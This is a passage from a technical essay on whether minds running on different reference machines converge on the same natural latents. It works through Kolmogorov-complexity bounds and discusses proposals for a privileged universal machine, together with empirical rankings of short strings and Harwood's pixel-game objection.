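*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how good an approximation can get. It imagines Alice and Bob watching an elephant through cameras in opposite corners of a room. Its measure of redundancy error is slightly more lenient, since it counts only what one feed would add about the latent for someone who has already seen the other. For any latent and any two feeds,

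(error from Alice's feed) + (error from Bob's feed) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + ε_med.

So the redundancy error must include anything in the latent beyond the information the feeds share, as well as any agreement between the feeds that the latent leaves unexplained. If the feeds are normally distributed and the latent explains all of their agreement, the redundancy error for each feed approaches half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and vanishes only if they are identical. If both conditions allow a little error, the best compromise for very similar feeds is about a fifth of a bit each.

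The same rule applies to the coin. For someone who wants the exact bias, doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate, which provides half a bit of information, whether the first run had a hundred flips or a million.

A loss of half a bit hardly matters if two feeds share twenty bits, but if they share less than one, the loss may exceed the information the concept captures. Natural latents are therefore most likely where the same information appears in many places, as with temperature. They are least likely where parts of the world are only loosely related. There the theorem gives no guarantee, and minds on different machines may well settle on different latents.

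### Whether a mind uses the latent

Even when a natural latent exists, Bob doesn't have to use it. If his latent is the complete state of one chunk of gas, he may have no separate concept of temperature to match Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect natural latents in practice. A natural latent contains the least information of any mediating latent, so a system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow bottleneck should tend to pass on only that information. It also contains everything that is redundant across the observables, so a system that has to keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track it. Neither argument relies on program length, but both add an assumption about the minds, since neither applies to a system with plenty of memory and reliable inputs.

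The theorem also puts no limit on how hard the translation is. If Bob encrypted the temperature with a fixed key, it would still count as the same concept as Alice's under the theorem, even though an engineer without the key couldn't read it. Whether a short program can turn one latent into the other is a separate question, and the answer again depends on the choice of reference machine.

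## Whether two different machines find the same latents

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (July 2024), Wentworth and Lorell extend natural latents from probabilities to shortest programs. A direct test of convergence would have two minds look for the shortest description of the same drinks on different machines. The post, which is about a customer and a bartender, comes close, but both minds use the same machine.

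In the story, the customer points at one glass, and the bartender points to a drawing to check. These two examples are enough, which is puzzling because learning each other's categories by brute force would take far more.

### Natural latents for shortest programs

Suppose that both have seen the same n drinks, and that a binary string xᵢ describes each one. A machine T produces xᵢ from two inputs, a latent Λ that serves for all the drinks and a string φᵢ with the details of drink i. The two conditions on a latent then become conditions on length:

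- *Mediation*: Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ together are within ε bits of the shortest strings for which T(Λ, φᵢ) = xᵢ for every i.
- *Redundancy*: for each drink separately, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ together are within ε′ bits of the shortest strings for which T(Λ′, φ′ᵢ) = xᵢ.

The mediation and redundancy conditions are each easy to satisfy alone. Λ satisfies mediation if it contains a compressed description of every drink, with φᵢ = i to select one, and an empty Λ′ satisfies redundancy. But a mediating latent has to contain whatever is relevant to more than one drink, and a redundant latent can contain only what is present in every drink. A latent that satisfies both conditions, such as a recipe without the exact position of the ice, is natural.

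Write K(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it is given x. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is all the drinks together and O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of". So a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. The proof has three steps, each of which ignores terms of the size of log K(x):

1. Since Λ could simply contain the shortest program for all the drinks, a near-optimal Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ can't be much longer than K(x). It therefore has no room for repetition, and the drinks share at most ε bits beyond what is in Λ.
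2. Λ′ and φ′ᵢ together are a nearly shortest program for xᵢ. Given a string, it takes few extra bits to specify any nearly shortest program for it, because such a program contains little that isn't already in the string. So K(Λ′|xᵢ) is at most about ε′.
3. Two drinks each contain nearly all of Λ′, but they share almost nothing beyond Λ. So Λ must contain nearly all of Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell do the third step with diagrams from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. Their main tool is the "Dangly Bit Lemma": if X determines Y, one can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram, and the errors add. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the diagrams with a few lines of algebra and remarks that the derivation works almost identically for Kolmogorov complexity. The derivation carries over because, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov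 Complexity*, every linear inequality that holds for entropies also holds for Kolmogorov complexities, up to a logarithmic error.

This correspondence gives the constants that the O hides. For two drinks,

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε + 2ε′ + O(log K(x)),

which has the same form as the bound that Wentworth and Lorell proved for entropies.

If the customer and the bartender each find a natural latent, the theorem applies in both directions, so a short program converts either latent into the other. A new drink that the bartender mixes from one latent plus fresh random details also fits the other latent.

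A real bar has several kinds of drink. The post's example has eight glasses, with one latent natural over glasses 1, 2, 5 and 7, another over 3 and 4, and a third over 6 and 8. Glasses in different groups share no information. The customer and the bartender can find these groups independently by linking any two glasses that share information and seeing which ones end up connected.

### The same bar with two machines

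In a footnote to the post, Wentworth and Lorell suggest accounting for different machines by adding to ε and ε′ the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other. They don't work this out, so the derivation and numbers below are a worked example.

Let the customer use machine U and the bartender machine V. As before, U needs a bits to simulate V, and V needs b bits to simulate U. V can run the customer's description of the drinks if we add an interpreter for U to the latent, which costs b bits. As in the emulation reply, the best description on U is at most a bits longer than the best one on V. A latent that is within ε of optimal on U is therefore within ε + a + b of optimal on V. The interpreter is part of the latent, so the extra cost is the same for eight drinks as for eight thousand. The argument works for both conditions, and the theorem becomes

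K_V(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + a + b + log K(x)),

where Λ′ is now the customer's latent and Λ the bartender's. The left side is the number of bits that the bartender still lacks about what the customer means.

Suppose that each machine needs 500 bits to simulate the other and that each latent is exactly optimal on its own machine. If the hidden multiple were 1, the bartender's latent would leave at most 1,000 bits of the customer's latent undetermined, plus logarithmic terms. That is 2% of a 50,000-bit latent, so the bartender's latent would determine nearly all of the customer's. For a 300-bit latent, the bound is useless, because the bartender could write out the customer's whole latent in about 300 bits without having any concept of the drink.

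The hidden multiple is not always 1. In the two-drink formula, the redundancy error counts twice, so adding a + b to ε′ adds 2,000 bits to the bound. We can reduce this to 1,000 by skipping a step. On U, a program of about ε′ bits extracts Λ′ from any one drink, and V can run that program with b extra bits. The bound is then ε + 2ε′ + 2b, which doesn't include a.

More drinks help a little further. Suppose that the bartender lacks h bits of the customer's latent. Any single drink supplies all but ε′ + b of them, so n drinks supply at least n(h − ε′ − b) bits between them. But there are only h different bits to supply, so the rest is repetition, and mediation limits repetition to ε. Rearranging gives

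h ≤ (ε + n(ε′ + b)) / (n − 1),

plus logarithmic terms. With b = 500 and no other errors, this is 1,000 bits for two drinks and 505 for a hundred and one. It never falls below 500, however many drinks the two of them see. Shared data outweighs the difference between two machines when the question is which predictions to make, but here it can only halve the cost.

The logarithmic terms are not negligible either. If all the drinks together have a complexity of a million bits, log K(x) is about 20, and ten such terms would add 200 bits. A commenter on the post asked whether the constants in the O depend on anything besides the choice of universal machine, but that dependence alone is a problem for small latents. On a machine that requires a thousand zeros before every program, splitting one program into two adds a thousand bits, and the proof splits programs several times.

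### Whether the lost bits matter

It is easy to build two machines on which the bartender really does lack 500 bits, so the bound isn't weak just because the proof is. Let U work exactly like V, except that it first flips some of the latent's first 500 bits according to a fixed random key. Each machine then needs about 500 bits to simulate the other, nearly all of them for the key. The customer's best latent is the bartender's best latent with the key applied, so the bartender needs the key to compute the customer's latent from their own. If the latent has only 300 bits, the bartender needs 300 bits of the key, so having their own latent doesn't reduce the number of bits they need.

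Still, the two don't really disagree about drinks, because both latents generate the same drinks from the same details. It is as if the customer wrote the recipes in cipher. So a large K_V(Λ′|Λ) doesn't prove that two minds have different concepts.

With another pair of machines, the latents do differ in content. Suppose that all eight drinks of one kind come in the same ornate glass. The shape of the glass takes 500 bits to describe on the bartender's machine, V, but the customer's machine, U, has a 5-bit codeword for it. Describing the glass separately for each drink would waste 3,500 bits on V, so the bartender's latent has to include it. Repeating the codeword on U wastes only 35 bits. A customer who accepts any latent within 50 bits of the optimum can therefore leave the glass out and treat it as a detail that happens to recur. The bartender would then think that a drink in a plain tumbler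 was the wrong drink, but the customer might not.

The groups can change as well. With the same constants, the information that two drinks share can differ between the machines by up to a + 2b, or 1,500 bits. Two drinks that share 10,000 bits on one machine share at least 8,500 on the other and will be in the same group on both. But two drinks that share 1,200 bits on U might share none on V. The post leaves open how approximation affects whether the grouping is unique, even for a single machine.

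A defender of convergence has a good reply to the problem of small latents, because the two minds don't need a new interpreter for each concept. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of drink, each with a latent of 300 bits. For any one kind, the bound of 1,000 bits is useless because it is larger than the latent. But let x₁ contain one drink of every kind, and x₂ a second drink of every kind. The 100 latents together are then a single natural latent of 30,000 bits over x₁ and x₂, and the same bound applies to all of them at once, an average of 10 bits per kind.

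So most of a large vocabulary has to match, but the bound doesn't determine which part. The missing 1,000 bits could be spread thinly over every concept, or 97 kinds of drink could match perfectly while the two versions of each of the other three share almost nothing. An average over the vocabulary therefore gives little assurance that one particular small concept can be found inside another mind.

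### A translator in the shared background

Wentworth and Lorell give the machine access to a database of everything the customer and the bartender already know. They consider this the main reason to expect simple latents in a complicated world. For example, all drinks in a bar are liquids in containers, and without the database this shared information would link every drink to every other.

One could also put the interpreter in the database. V could then simulate U with a few bits, and the 2b in the bound would nearly vanish. This is mathematically sound. In the example of the ornate glass, the interpreter contains the description of the glass, so a bartender who has the interpreter can also refer to the glass in a few bits.

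But the database can contain only what each inductor expects the other to know, and the post justifies even this by assuming that they use the same machine. If they don't, the bartender has to learn which machine the customer uses. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying one interpreter among 2^500 equally probable ones takes at least 500 answers. That is far more than people exchange over one drink, but not much for two people who have known each other for years. Once the bartender has the interpreter, he can use it for every later order. The reply therefore still requires this information, but assumes the two minds acquired it earlier, when they learned about each other.

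The bartender must also understand the answers. A "yes" is useful only to someone who already knows what "yes" means, and the customer may misunderstand the question. In *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, Leshno and Sudan (2013) treat a common interpretation of messages as something two players must reach by repeatedly playing a coordination game. They ask whether the players can guarantee that, after a finite period of learning, they will coordinate in every later round. Two minds that have not yet gone through such a period can't assume that they already share a translator.

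Wentworth and Lorell's best guess is that natural latents organise most background knowledge too, so two minds can also coordinate on which knowledge to use. For minds with different machines, this leads to a regress, because they would need the theorem to match their background concepts, and the same translation constants would apply there. At the first layer, where they have no shared background, the constants would apply in full. If that layer contains many large concepts, 1,000 bits may be a small part of it.

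The shared-background reply is strongest for minds that grew up talking to each other. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to cover minds that share only an environment, and such minds have no obvious way to get an interpreter for each other's machines.

### Kosoy's review and the question of existence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, reviewed the post. She considers the result evidence that natural latents are useful for foundational questions about agents, and are not just a product of treating Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend on which) as the right way to describe the world. She also found the proof interesting because it uses a version of Bayesian networks for individual strings, which she had not seen before.

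*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) provides such a version. It replaces random variables with strings, and statistical independence with the absence of shared algorithmic information, to infer causes from single objects. Its equations hold up to constants that don't depend on the strings but may depend on the Turing machine, so machine dependence enters in the same way.

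Kosoy's main criticism is that the post contains no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents of this kind exist. A theorem about natural latents would be of little interest if there were none. She suggests a construction:

1. Choose a universal machine T.
2. Let Λ be a complex program for a function that always gives an output.
3. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be long random strings.
4. Set xᵢ = T(Λ, φᵢ).

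She guesses, without being certain, that Λ will then very probably be a natural latent for the xᵢ.

A simple example shows that natural latents can exist. Let Λ contain a random string s of 50,000 bits, and let the program print s followed by φᵢ. The shortest description of all the outputs contains s once and each φᵢ once, so Λ mediates. Any single output contains s in full, so Λ is also redundant, up to small terms.

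The construction doesn't work for every complex program. Suppose Λ contains a table of 1,024 random rows of 50 bits each, and the program prints φᵢ followed by the row whose number is the first ten bits of φᵢ. The table has 51,200 bits, but each output reveals only 50 of them, so Λ is far from redundant. Kosoy's construction therefore also requires that each output be enough to recover nearly all of the program. Real categories plausibly differ in how much one member reveals about the category. You can learn most of what there is to know about shots of vodka from one shot, but rather little about mammals from one mammal.

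For some data, no natural latent exists at all. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, describes a case from geometry. Take a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with 2ⁿ elements, so that each number takes n bits. A random point (x, y) takes 2n bits, and so does a random line y = mx + c. If the point lies on the line, the pair takes only 3n bits, because x, m and c determine y. The point and the line thus share n bits of information. But no string of n bits can be computed from either one alone with little extra help. For every string z,

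K(z) ≤ 2K(z | point) + 2K(z | line) + O(log n).

The complexity of a latent with redundancy error ε′ is therefore at most about 4ε′, so the latent can account for at most about 4ε′ of the n shared bits. The rest count as mediation error, so ε + 4ε′ must be at least about n. If n is 1,000 and the two errors are equal, each is at least about 200 bits.

Here the customer and the bartender could disagree even if they used the same machine. The point and the line are each a perfect mediating latent, but someone who has one still needs n more bits to specify the other.

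We can't recognise such cases by complexity alone. Two strings that consist of a common random n-bit part, each followed by its own random n-bit part, also take 2n bits each and 3n together, yet their common part is a natural latent. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) notes that two pairs of strings can match in all their complexities while only one pair has shared information that a single string can capture. The bad cases aren't necessarily unusual strings, either. In *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015), the strings whose common information nobody can extract are "stochastic", meaning that each is a typical outcome of some simple probability distribution.

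Changing the machine has only a limited effect on whether a natural latent exists. As derived earlier, if one exists on U with certain errors, one exists on V with errors at most a + b larger. When n is much greater than the translation constants, the point and the line have no good natural latent on either machine, and the two strings with a common part have one on both. The choice of machine can determine whether a natural latent exists only when the latent is about as small as the constants.

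The theorem also takes the strings x₁, …, xₙ as given. Wentworth and Lorell say their "most egregious simplification" is assuming that the customer and the bartender already divide the world into the same drinks. A follow-up post, *abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov*, objects that this shared division is much of what needs explaining, such as why people treat a strawberry as a unit, but not half a strawberry together with half a table. The post proposes starting from several complete world models and looking for the parts they would share in their shortest joint description. That would avoid assuming a common list of objects, but someone would still have to choose the machine used to measure the joint description.

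Kosoy raises a different difficulty, that real categories depend partly on values. Some features matter more than others for an agent's decisions, and this affects which categories are useful to it. She thinks no formalism as general as the post's can capture this, though rate-distortion theory might capture part of it. That theory studies how few bits are enough when certain errors are acceptable, and it can give more weight to errors in the features that matter.

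Her point also applies to the bits missing between two machines, since each counts equally toward the bound. A drink's colour might take ten bits and its alcohol content another ten. A gap of 1,000 bits could include both, so a bartender who has the other 49,000 bits right can still serve alcohol to a customer who doesn't drink it.

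## Whether any reference machine is privileged

The customer and the bartender lose bits in translation because they use different machines. If there were a good reason for every mind to measure program length on one particular machine, or on a few machines with tiny translation constants between them, most of the problem would disappear. But nothing in the theory so far ranks either machine in the planet example above the other, even though V looks contrived next to U.

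### Machines that simulate each other at random

One natural idea is that rigged machines should be hard to simulate. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with a string s of a million coin flips and an ordinary machine, N. A rigged machine, R, prints s if its first input bit is 0 and runs N on the rest of the input if it is 1. R can simulate N with one extra bit, but N needs about a million bits to simulate R, because the program has to contain s.

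Comparing a single pair of machines can mislead, since a designer can also build a machine that needs a long program to simulate an ordinary one. So Müller compares all universal machines at once, using a random walk. Once a machine has read the first bit of its input, it acts as a new machine on the rest. For example, R becomes N after reading a 1. From any universal machine, at least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine. The walk follows that bit, or a fair coin flip decides if both bits do. A walk that starts at R moves straight to N, but it can return only if its bits happen to spell out a million-bit program.

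Suppose that the walk settled down and spent a fixed share μ(U) of its time at each machine U. These shares would form a stationary distribution, which satisfies

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U), summed over every universal V,

where P(V → U) is the chance that one step leads from V to U. We could then average the Solomonoff priors of all machines with these weights. Young's average over machines needed someone to choose the weights, but here the machines themselves would determine them.

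Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the full class of universal machines. The proof constructs an endless family M₁, M₂, M₃ and onwards. Machine Mᵢ reads a block of i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. Otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the family is universal, since i zeros are enough to reach the ordinary one. But i zeros in a row have a probability of only 2^(−i), so the probability that the walk stays in the family forever is

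(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never coming back. Because every universal machine can reach every other, a walk that starts at any of them also has some chance of never returning. The probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls towards zero, so the long-run probabilities are all zero and can't add up to 1.

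A second proof explains the failure better. It applies a computable, reversible rule for swapping strings to the outputs of every machine. If one machine simulates another, its relabelled version simulates the other's relabelled version with the same program. The pattern of which machines simulate which is therefore unchanged, so a stationary distribution would have to give each machine the same weight as its relabelled version. Every string would then be as probable as infinitely many others, which is possible only if they all have probability zero.

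In the grue example, machine G is a relabelled version of U. For any machine U can simulate, G can simulate the relabelled version with a program of the same length. So even if we knew exactly which machines simulate which, we could not tell whether U or G is the normal one.

Some narrower classes of machines do have a stationary distribution. For example, we could pick a ten-bit string and a universal machine, then admit only machines that restart as that universal machine whenever the string appears in their input. The walk then keeps returning to the chosen machine, which gets a weight of at least 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. But someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also shows that relabelling the outputs of any class with a stationary distribution produces another class that has one too.

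Even in a class that works, the weights may not penalise rigged machines much. Write K_C(D) for the number of bits that machine C needs to simulate machine D. Müller proves that

2^(−K_C(D)) ≤ μ(D) / μ(C) ≤ 2^(K_D(C)).

If N and R belonged to the same class, the only guarantee would be that R had at most twice the weight of N. A machine that is harder to simulate has a lower minimum weight, but its actual weight need not be lower.

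Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence must fail, because relabelling is always possible. For example, the state of a box of gas becomes a different string if we list the velocities before the positions. This seems right for any method that uses only facts about the machines, but too strong as a general claim. A method could also use facts about what the strings represent, and minds in the same environment get their strings from the same physical world.

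### Choosing the smallest machine

A simpler proposal is to use the smallest universal machine. R has a million bits built into it, so this rule should easily favor N. Delahaye and Zenil mention earlier attempts to justify using two very small languages, lambda calculus and combinatory logic, because they are natural. Tromp's 232-bit universal machine would be a strong candidate.

However, the 232 bits are measured in Tromp's own language. Ranking the candidates by how many bits a given machine needs to simulate them would always put that machine first, because it can simulate itself with an empty program.

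Counting the states in a Turing machine's table is also a way of measuring length in a language, though it looks more neutral. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) uses a format in which there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines with n states and two symbols, so it takes about 33 bits to pick out a four-state machine and about 45 bits to pick out a five-state one. Another format would give different lengths. A universal machine can also have just two states if it has enough symbols, or just two symbols if it has enough states, so identifying the "smallest" one requires deciding how to weigh states against symbols.

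Requiring the reference machine to be small does not settle the choice between *Ellipse* and *Epicycle*, because even Tromp's language and Brainfuck, which are both tiny, are too far apart. The regress would matter little if the smallest machines under all sensible measures of size were close together. Smallness would then limit the choice to a narrow class, which would probably exclude R and any machine with a built-in planetary table.

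The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts which concepts minds will have, so it depends on the machine they actually use rather than the one they should use. A proof that the smallest universal machine is the correct standard would not show that anyone's concepts conform to it, because brains and neural networks are nowhere near that small.

### Program length as physical cost

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, tries to escape the regress by measuring programs in physical units. The complexity of a message x is the volume of the smallest device that can emit it:

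C_V(x) = min { V(M) : M emits x },

where M ranges over all physically possible devices. A device might emit photons, for example, with one frequency for each symbol. In effect, the universe is the reference machine. To get a prior, Özkural gives each device a weight proportional to e^(−λV(M)), where λ is a positive constant, and adds up the weights of all the devices that emit a message beginning with x.

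Rigging the machine now takes up physical space, because R has to store its million bits somewhere. Özkural uses this against the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, whose objection to algorithmic information relies on numbering programs in strange orders. In nature, implementing such an order requires hardware.

The same answer can be given to the grue problem. A device that sends one signal until time t and another afterwards needs a clock or a counter, and renaming the colours doesn't make the clock smaller. Norton argued that science can use facts that break the symmetry between green and grue, and the volume of a clock may be one such fact. But this answer works only if the volume includes whatever reads the message. A sensor that swapped its two symbols after the t-th photon would move the counter out of the device and into the definition of "emit", which Özkural admits still has to be worked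 out.

The proposal assumes that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, that a region of limited size and energy holds a limited amount of information, as the Bekenstein bound implies, and that the observable universe is finite, so that the weights have a finite sum. These assumptions have good support, but nobody has a complete theory of computation at the lowest level of nature, so nobody can calculate the smallest volume for an interesting message.

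Some arbitrary choices also remain. Özkural proposes six more measures, based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), and these may rank devices differently, since a compact device may use more energy than a bulky one. The constant λ is a worse problem. Özkural prefers to measure volume in Planck units, which are built from the constants of nature, and calls λ = 1 the unbiased value, though a smaller one may be better. A cubic micrometre, roughly the volume of a bacterium, contains about 10^86 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, adding that volume to a device would divide its weight by e^(10^86), and no mind could collect enough evidence to make up for that. With a small enough λ, a few observations would be enough to offset the added volume.

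This machine would be hopeless to work with at human scale because it describes everything in terms of the smallest parts of nature. Özkural therefore adds a memory bank of prior knowledge and conditions all probabilities on it. He reports that Solomonoff also found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Two minds with different memory banks will still disagree about what is simple, but if the banks contain only what each mind has learned, more shared data can reduce the disagreement.

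### Rankings of short strings

We could check whether unrelated kinds of machine agree, instead of arguing for one machine. Zenil, Delahaye and several co-authors have made this check for short strings. Delahaye and Zenil propose calling a model of computation "natural" if it preserves an order that other models also converge on.

Their method uses the coding theorem in reverse. They run a large collection of small machines, count how often each string comes out, and take −log₂ of its frequency as an estimate of its complexity. Among two-state Turing machines, 000 accounts for 43.6% of the three-bit outputs, which gives 1.2 bits, while 001 accounts for 0.3%, which gives 8.4 bits.

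Within one formalism, the rankings are stable. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) compares Turing machines with three and four states on 128 strings and finds a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Soler-Toscano and colleagues then covered all 27 trillion five-state machines, using symmetries so that they had to generate only 4/11 of them. They stopped each run after 500 steps, and in a trial with 12.3 billion machines, only 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. The five-state machines printed 99,608 different strings. For the 1,832 that four-state machines can also print, the rank correlation was 0.93.

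In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), the same team also found that the method's estimates agree with the number of instructions in the smallest machine that prints each string. But none of this tests a change of language, because a four-state machine is a five-state machine that never uses its fifth state.

Two studies compared different formalisms. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 two-state Turing machines and the 256 simplest cellular automata, which update each cell in a row according to its neighbours. They grouped strings that are reversals or 0–1 swaps of each other and ranked the groups. In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), Zenil and Delahaye used 2,000 three-state Turing machines, 2,000 more complicated cellular automata and 2,000 Post tag systems, which delete symbols from the front of a string and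 add others at the end. They ran the Turing machines and automata for 100 steps and ranked all the strings of a given length found inside the outputs. The table shows the rank correlations between Turing machines and cellular automata.

| String length | Delahaye and Zenil | Groups ranked | Zenil and Delahaye | Strings ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.94 | 6 | 0.37 | 16 |
| 5 bits | 0.78 | 9 | 0.24 or 0.30 (both printed) | 32 |
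| 6 bits | 0.44 | 15 | 0 | 64 |
| 7 bits | 0.66 | 14 | 0.03 | 128 |
| 12 bits | 0.80 | 11 | not tested | |

The tag systems agreed with neither of the others at four bits, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.02.

The grouping may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Without it, a string and its mirror image can rank differently by chance, which adds noise. But the high correlations rest on a ranking of only 11 of the 1,056 possible groups of twelve-bit strings.

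*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) later said that the three-way comparison had found convergence in values and ranking, which these correlations hardly support. Zenil and colleagues' own experiments extend the method to models weaker than Turing machines. They attribute up to 60% of the weakest model's bias towards simple strings to the bias that full Turing machines have. They also found that machines with no halting state diverge from ordinary Turing machines even when given more states. They leave open how many formalisms converge, and whether those that do outnumber the rest.

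The results give some support to convergence. Even with a translation constant of 30 bits, the invariance theorem would allow strings this short to come in any order, so any agreement between formalisms is more than the theorem requires. But the agreement may come mostly from strings like 0000, which almost any repetitive process produces. And people designed all these formalisms, most of which work by small local changes to a row of symbols. A collection of relabelled machines like G would give a different order, and only a prior sense of what is natural excludes them from the sample.

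Short strings also provide little evidence about models. The rarest string from the five-state machines had a frequency of about one in a billion, or 30 bits, so the experiment covers complexities only up to about 30 bits. Reaching 100 bits the same way would require running roughly 2^100 machines. Two languages could agree perfectly within the first 30 bits and still disagree about *Ellipse* and *Epicycle*, which each take over 100 bits on machine U. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil et al., 2016) still treats the existence of a natural universal machine as an open question.

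### Living with an arbitrary choice

Perhaps nobody needs a privileged machine. In practice, people who use Solomonoff's theory imagine something like Python and trust any comparison that isn't close.

One argument for this attitude is that every prior must eventually favour short programs. There are infinitely many programs and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so all the sufficiently long ones must be very improbable. But this constraint is very weak. A prior could make longer programs more probable than shorter ones up to a billion bits, and only then begin to decline. It would still hold if someone shuffled the probabilities among the programs at random. So the constraint gives no reason to prefer Python to G.

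An arbitrary choice of reference machine is tolerable if everyone makes the same one. Scientists who all adopted Python would get the same ranking of planetary models, even though another language might have given a different one. But the natural abstraction hypothesis also covers minds that never agreed on a convention. For them, an arbitrary choice is safe only when every machine they might plausibly use gives the same answer. Those machines would all rank a short law as simpler than a table of 20 million bits, but they could differ on which of two short laws is simpler.

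### A machine as a bet about the world

Sterkenburg's objection applies to all these proposals. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing weights on hypotheses, so an argument for one machine is an argument for a particular inductive bias. The hypotheses a machine weights most heavily are no more likely to be true because the machine is small, elegant or typical of textbook formalisms. For example, someone who prefers U to G because U is smaller has already assumed that emeralds will probably stay green.

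The best reply is that such a bias may match the world. The known laws of physics would probably fit into a fairly short Python program, which suggests that ordinary languages describe the world well. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people developed mathematics and programming languages while trying to describe this world, and languages shaped by centuries of physics should be good at stating physics.

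Zenil and Delahaye looked for more direct evidence by comparing the outputs of their machines with human DNA, pictures from the web and files on a hard drive. For four-bit strings, the files had a rank correlation of 0.5 with cellular automata and 0.29 with Turing machines. For seven-bit strings, these figures fell to 0 and 0.07. The results give a little evidence that physical data share the biases of simple machines, but only for the shortest patterns.

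If we favour a machine because its bias has worked, our argument is empirical and faces the problem of induction. Before time t, a bias towards green and a bias towards grue have exactly the same record, so we can conclude that green will keep working only by using the bias we are trying to justify.

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that minds share a bias, not that they can justify it. Özkural similarly argues that evolution could produce brains that learn from experience without any proof that such learning works. If a bias is true of the world, minds that lack it will make worse predictions and should, in the long run, become rarer or change.

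Selection of this kind can't act on a mistake before it happens, so a mind that expects emeralds to be blue after t would do as well as any other until then. But it would have to keep track of the date, and if that takes energy, selection would favour the simpler mind even before t.

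## Which shared biases real minds have, and whether they are enough

If selection eliminates wasteful minds, the survivors may share a bias even though nobody can justify it. According to the fourth answer to machine dependence, which builds on this idea, minds on strange enough machines would have strange concepts, but no realistic mind runs on such a machine. The strength of this answer depends on what "realistic" means.

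### Four assumptions about realistic minds

At least four different assumptions could fill the gap:

- *Cheap translation*: there is a number c such that any mind's reference machine can simulate any other mind's machine with at most c extra bits.
- *Same physics*: all minds are physical systems in one universe, so their data come from the same laws, and memory and computation cost them energy, space and time.
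- *Limited resources*: no mind has more than a certain number of bits of memory, or more than a certain number of computing steps for each decision.
- *General capability*: all minds do nearly as well as their resources allow on a wide range of tasks, including tasks they learn of only after making their observations.

Of these shared biases, only short translations between machines limit machine dependence by themselves. If translating between any two machines takes at most c bits, two models whose lengths differ by at least 2c bits keep their order on every machine. The bartender's latent would leave at most about 2c bits of the customer's latent undetermined, plus the usual small errors. So c has to be small compared with the number of bits in the concepts in question.

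But c can't be tiny if the hypothesis is to cover a wide variety of minds. A machine needs a different translation program for each machine it simulates, and there are only 2,047 binary strings of ten bits or fewer, so a c of 10 allows at most 2,047 machines. A c of 100 allows about 10^30 and is still small compared with a 10,000-bit concept. Short translation programs are therefore compatible with a wide variety of minds in principle, though nobody knows how large c is for brains and neural networks.

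Sharing the same physics doesn't guarantee that two minds' languages are easy to translate into each other. One laptop can run both Python and Brainfuck, and it can also run machine G if it has a counter to keep track of t. Minds with limited resources can't store every observation or simulate every particle, so they have to summarise, but these limits don't determine which summary they use. General capability might determine it, because a mind that can't foresee its tasks has to keep whatever is relevant to many of them.

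### Harwood's pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood describes pairs of minds that differ in one respect, where one has a concept the other lacks, and asks whether this would refute the hypothesis. A mind with a colour camera may form a concept of blue that a mind with a black-and-white camera does not. Someone on a remote island may have no concept of a laptop. Harwood expects defenders to dismiss both cases, because the minds have different senses in the first and different environments in the second.

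The next case is a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, it gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. One perfect program has a separate rule for each square and colour, which makes 72 rules. Another sorts the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four. A learner with no pressure towards short programs might learn the first one and never form the concept of a top half.

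Harwood then gives two agents the same senses, board and limits, but different goals. The second agent gets points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the inner 4 by 4 block. It would probably form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead of "top half" and "bottom half".

If defenders respond to each case by adding a condition, the hypothesis covers only minds with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which minds share abstractions if they are identical in every respect. He also rejects the reply that people can learn other creatures' concepts, such as the ones behind the honeybee's dance. People had to study bees for years to learn those concepts, and they did it because they wanted to understand bees.

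Harwood doesn't mention reference machines, but we can add them to his game. Suppose one mind numbers the squares row by row, and another numbers them in a clockwise spiral inwards from the top left corner. For the first mind, the top half is "numbers up to 18", but the rim consists of five runs of numbers. For the second, the rim is "numbers up to 20", but the top half consists of three runs: 1–8, 19–25 and 32–34. The simplest category depends on the numbering, just as the simplest model depends on the machine.

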